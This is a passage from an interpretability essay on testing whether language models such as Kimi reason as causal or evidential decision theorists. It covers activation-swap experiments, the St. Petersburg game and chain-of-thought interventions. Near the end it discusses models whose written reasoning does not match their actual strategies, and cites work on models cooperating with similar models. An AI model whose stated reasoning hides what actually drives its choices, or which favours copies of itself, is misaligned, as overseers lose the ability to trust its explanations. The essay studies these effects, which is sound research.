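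This could have happened in at least three ways. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the other instance cooperates if Kimi does, and *p*₂ the probability that it cooperates if Kimi defects. The expected scores are then

cooperate: 2*p*₁ − 1 and defect: 2*p*₂.

With *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2. Three explanations of the training's effect fit Kimi's choices in the dilemmas. First, the training may have taught Kimi to use one probability for both acts, as a causal theorist does, which makes defecting always worth 1 point more. Second, it may have taught Kimi how often it cooperates. An evidential theorist who knows this about herself exactly learns nothing more about her twin from her own choice, so she defects too. Third, the training may have left the calculation unchanged and added a preference for defecting and for the theory that recommends it. The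 second explanation does not easily account for the change in Kimi's stated views.

An interchange test could narrow this down by copying the activations for *p*₁ and *p*₂ from the original Kimi into the trained one. If the trained Kimi cooperates again, the training probably changed the probabilities. If it still defects, the training more likely changed a later step. This assumes that the same activations represent the same thing in both versions, which the experimenter could check by copying the activations for a variable the training was unlikely to alter, such as a payoff.

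Similarity between players offers another quantitative check. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, a 2026 paper, reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions, where random answers would agree about 34% of the time. If a prompt told a model that the other player would match its choice with probability *m*, an evidential decision theorist should cooperate only if *m* exceeded 0.75, given the payoffs used for Kimi. A model that has only learned to be friendly to similar models would have no reason to switch at that threshold.

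Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested 28 language models on the St. Petersburg game. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, yet people offer only small amounts to play. Most of the models also offered small amounts. With some randomness in their answers, 26 of them made finite bids, and the median bid was $10.

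When the prompt limited the game to 20 tosses, its expected value became $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that figure. The limit removes the largest prizes, so a person should bid the same or less, but the models' bids typically went up. The models also responded only weakly or inconsistently when the prompt changed the player's wealth or occupation.

The study infers mechanisms from how answers vary with the prompt and doesn't look at activations. Its results suggest that the language model uses two procedures, recalling a customary answer to a famous puzzle and calculating expected value when the sum is finite. A researcher could test this by looking for the expected value inside the language model on both versions of the game. If changing the stored value alters the bid only in the 20-toss game, a single expected-utility model would describe the network poorly, and a combined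 model that assigns each game its own algorithm would describe it better.

### When the reasoning is written down

In most of these experiments, models had to answer immediately, but many current models write out their reasoning first. Doing so can reverse a model's choice, as it did for Llama-3-70B in the prisoner's dilemma. A decision calculation that produces a model's immediate answers may have no role when the model reasons in writing.

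A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token needs a pass through all the layers, and each pass can draw on the activations that earlier passes left at their positions in the text. *CausalFlip* (2026) writes the output as a sequence of reasoning tokens *s* followed by answer tokens *y*. For a prompt *x*,

P(*s*, *y* | *x*) = P(*s* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *s*).

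A language model's answer depends on its written reasoning as well as on the prompt. The model generates the answer from a probability conditional on both, but this doesn't make it an evidential decision theorist, since a model could write out a causal calculation by the same process.

The low-level model therefore has to include the prompt, every generated token, and the activations of every pass. If a model with 32 layers writes 300 tokens before its answer, a variable could be at any of 9,600 combinations of layer and position. Models also usually choose each token partly at random. An experimenter can treat the random draws as extra inputs and reuse them in the base run and the swapped run, so that any difference between the runs comes from the swap.

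The effect of a swap depends on its timing as well as its location. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied models that reason through a series of internal states without writing them as text. Replacing the state at the start of the series with one from another problem made the model give the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. Replacing the state at the fifth step did so in only 0.5%. An experimenter who tested only the fifth step would have concluded that the model didn't use the intermediate result, even though it affected the answer early in the series. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats each step as a separate variable in a causal model and measures how changing one affects the others.

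In written reasoning, a later pass can also recompute a value from the text and so undo a swap. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic at two stages of a model's training. On 64 new pairs of problems, the swap produced the predicted answer once at one stage and eight times at the other. Recomputation may be one reason the swap usually failed, since the digits that determine the carry remain in the text. But the search also had only 1,024 pairs to learn from, so it may have missed the right coordinates.

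To separate the two routes, an experimenter has to intervene on the text as well as on the activations. She could use the earlier pair of lottery questions on which a causal theorist takes the sure sum both times. In the base, *q* is 0.5, and the model writes that both boxes are worth $501,000, less than the sure $600,000. The source's *q* of 0.7 would make them worth $701,000. The experimenter runs three versions of the base question:

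| Intervention | If the answer follows the written figure | If the answer follows unwritten activations |
|---|---|---|
| Swap *q* before the model writes, then let it write freely | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Swap *q*, but force the model to repeat the base run's text | Sure sum | Both boxes |
| Leave *q* alone, but change the written $501,000 to $701,000 | Both boxes | Sure sum |

The first version measures the total effect of *q*, the second blocks the route through the text, and the third uses only that route. If the model takes the sure sum in all three, the swap probably missed *q*, or the model reached its answer in some other way. In the third version, the model may correct the $701,000 figure because it doesn't fit the stated probability. Its answer would then seem independent of the text, even though the model used the text to make the correction. The experimenter should let the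 model continue writing after the edit and score the runs with corrections separately. Forced text can also be text that the model would never produce, so she should record the probability the model assigns to it.

The base and source runs usually differ in wording and length, so it is unclear which positions correspond. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) avoids this difficulty on mathematical word problems by copying activations from every token of a written solution, one token and one layer at a time, into the last position of a prompt that asks only for the answer. The same design could test a decision model. If copying activations from the sentence that calculates one option's value changes the model's immediate answer as the algorithm predicts, the activations at that point in the text contain a usable result of the calculation.

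Results from models that answer immediately may not carry over to models that reason first. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar looked at activations before a model starts to write, searching for a direction linked to cognitive biases such as neglecting base rates. Adding this direction steered an ordinary instruction-following model, but it didn't transfer cleanly to a closely related model trained to reason at length. A map for *p*₁ would likewise need to be tested for transfer before anyone used it on a reasoning model.

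Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable substitute for these tests, because the text may not be what determines the choice, even when the model seems to state a decision theory by writing "my twin will choose as I do." *Persona Vectors in Games* changed models' traits, such as altruism, by adding directions to their activations. This usually shifted both the models' strategies and their explanations, but sometimes the explanations did not match the strategies.

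The text can also contain more than one calculation. In a transcript from the start of its training on twin dilemmas, Kimi K2.6 first concluded that defecting was better whatever the other instance did. It then argued that an identical model would make the same choice, returned to the first argument, and finally cooperated, giving the identical-model argument as its reason. An experimenter could stop the text after each argument, ask for an immediate answer, and see where the choice changes. She could then replace the sentence about the identical model with one about an unrelated player and let Kimi finish. If it still cooperated, the identical-model argument probably didn't determine its choice.
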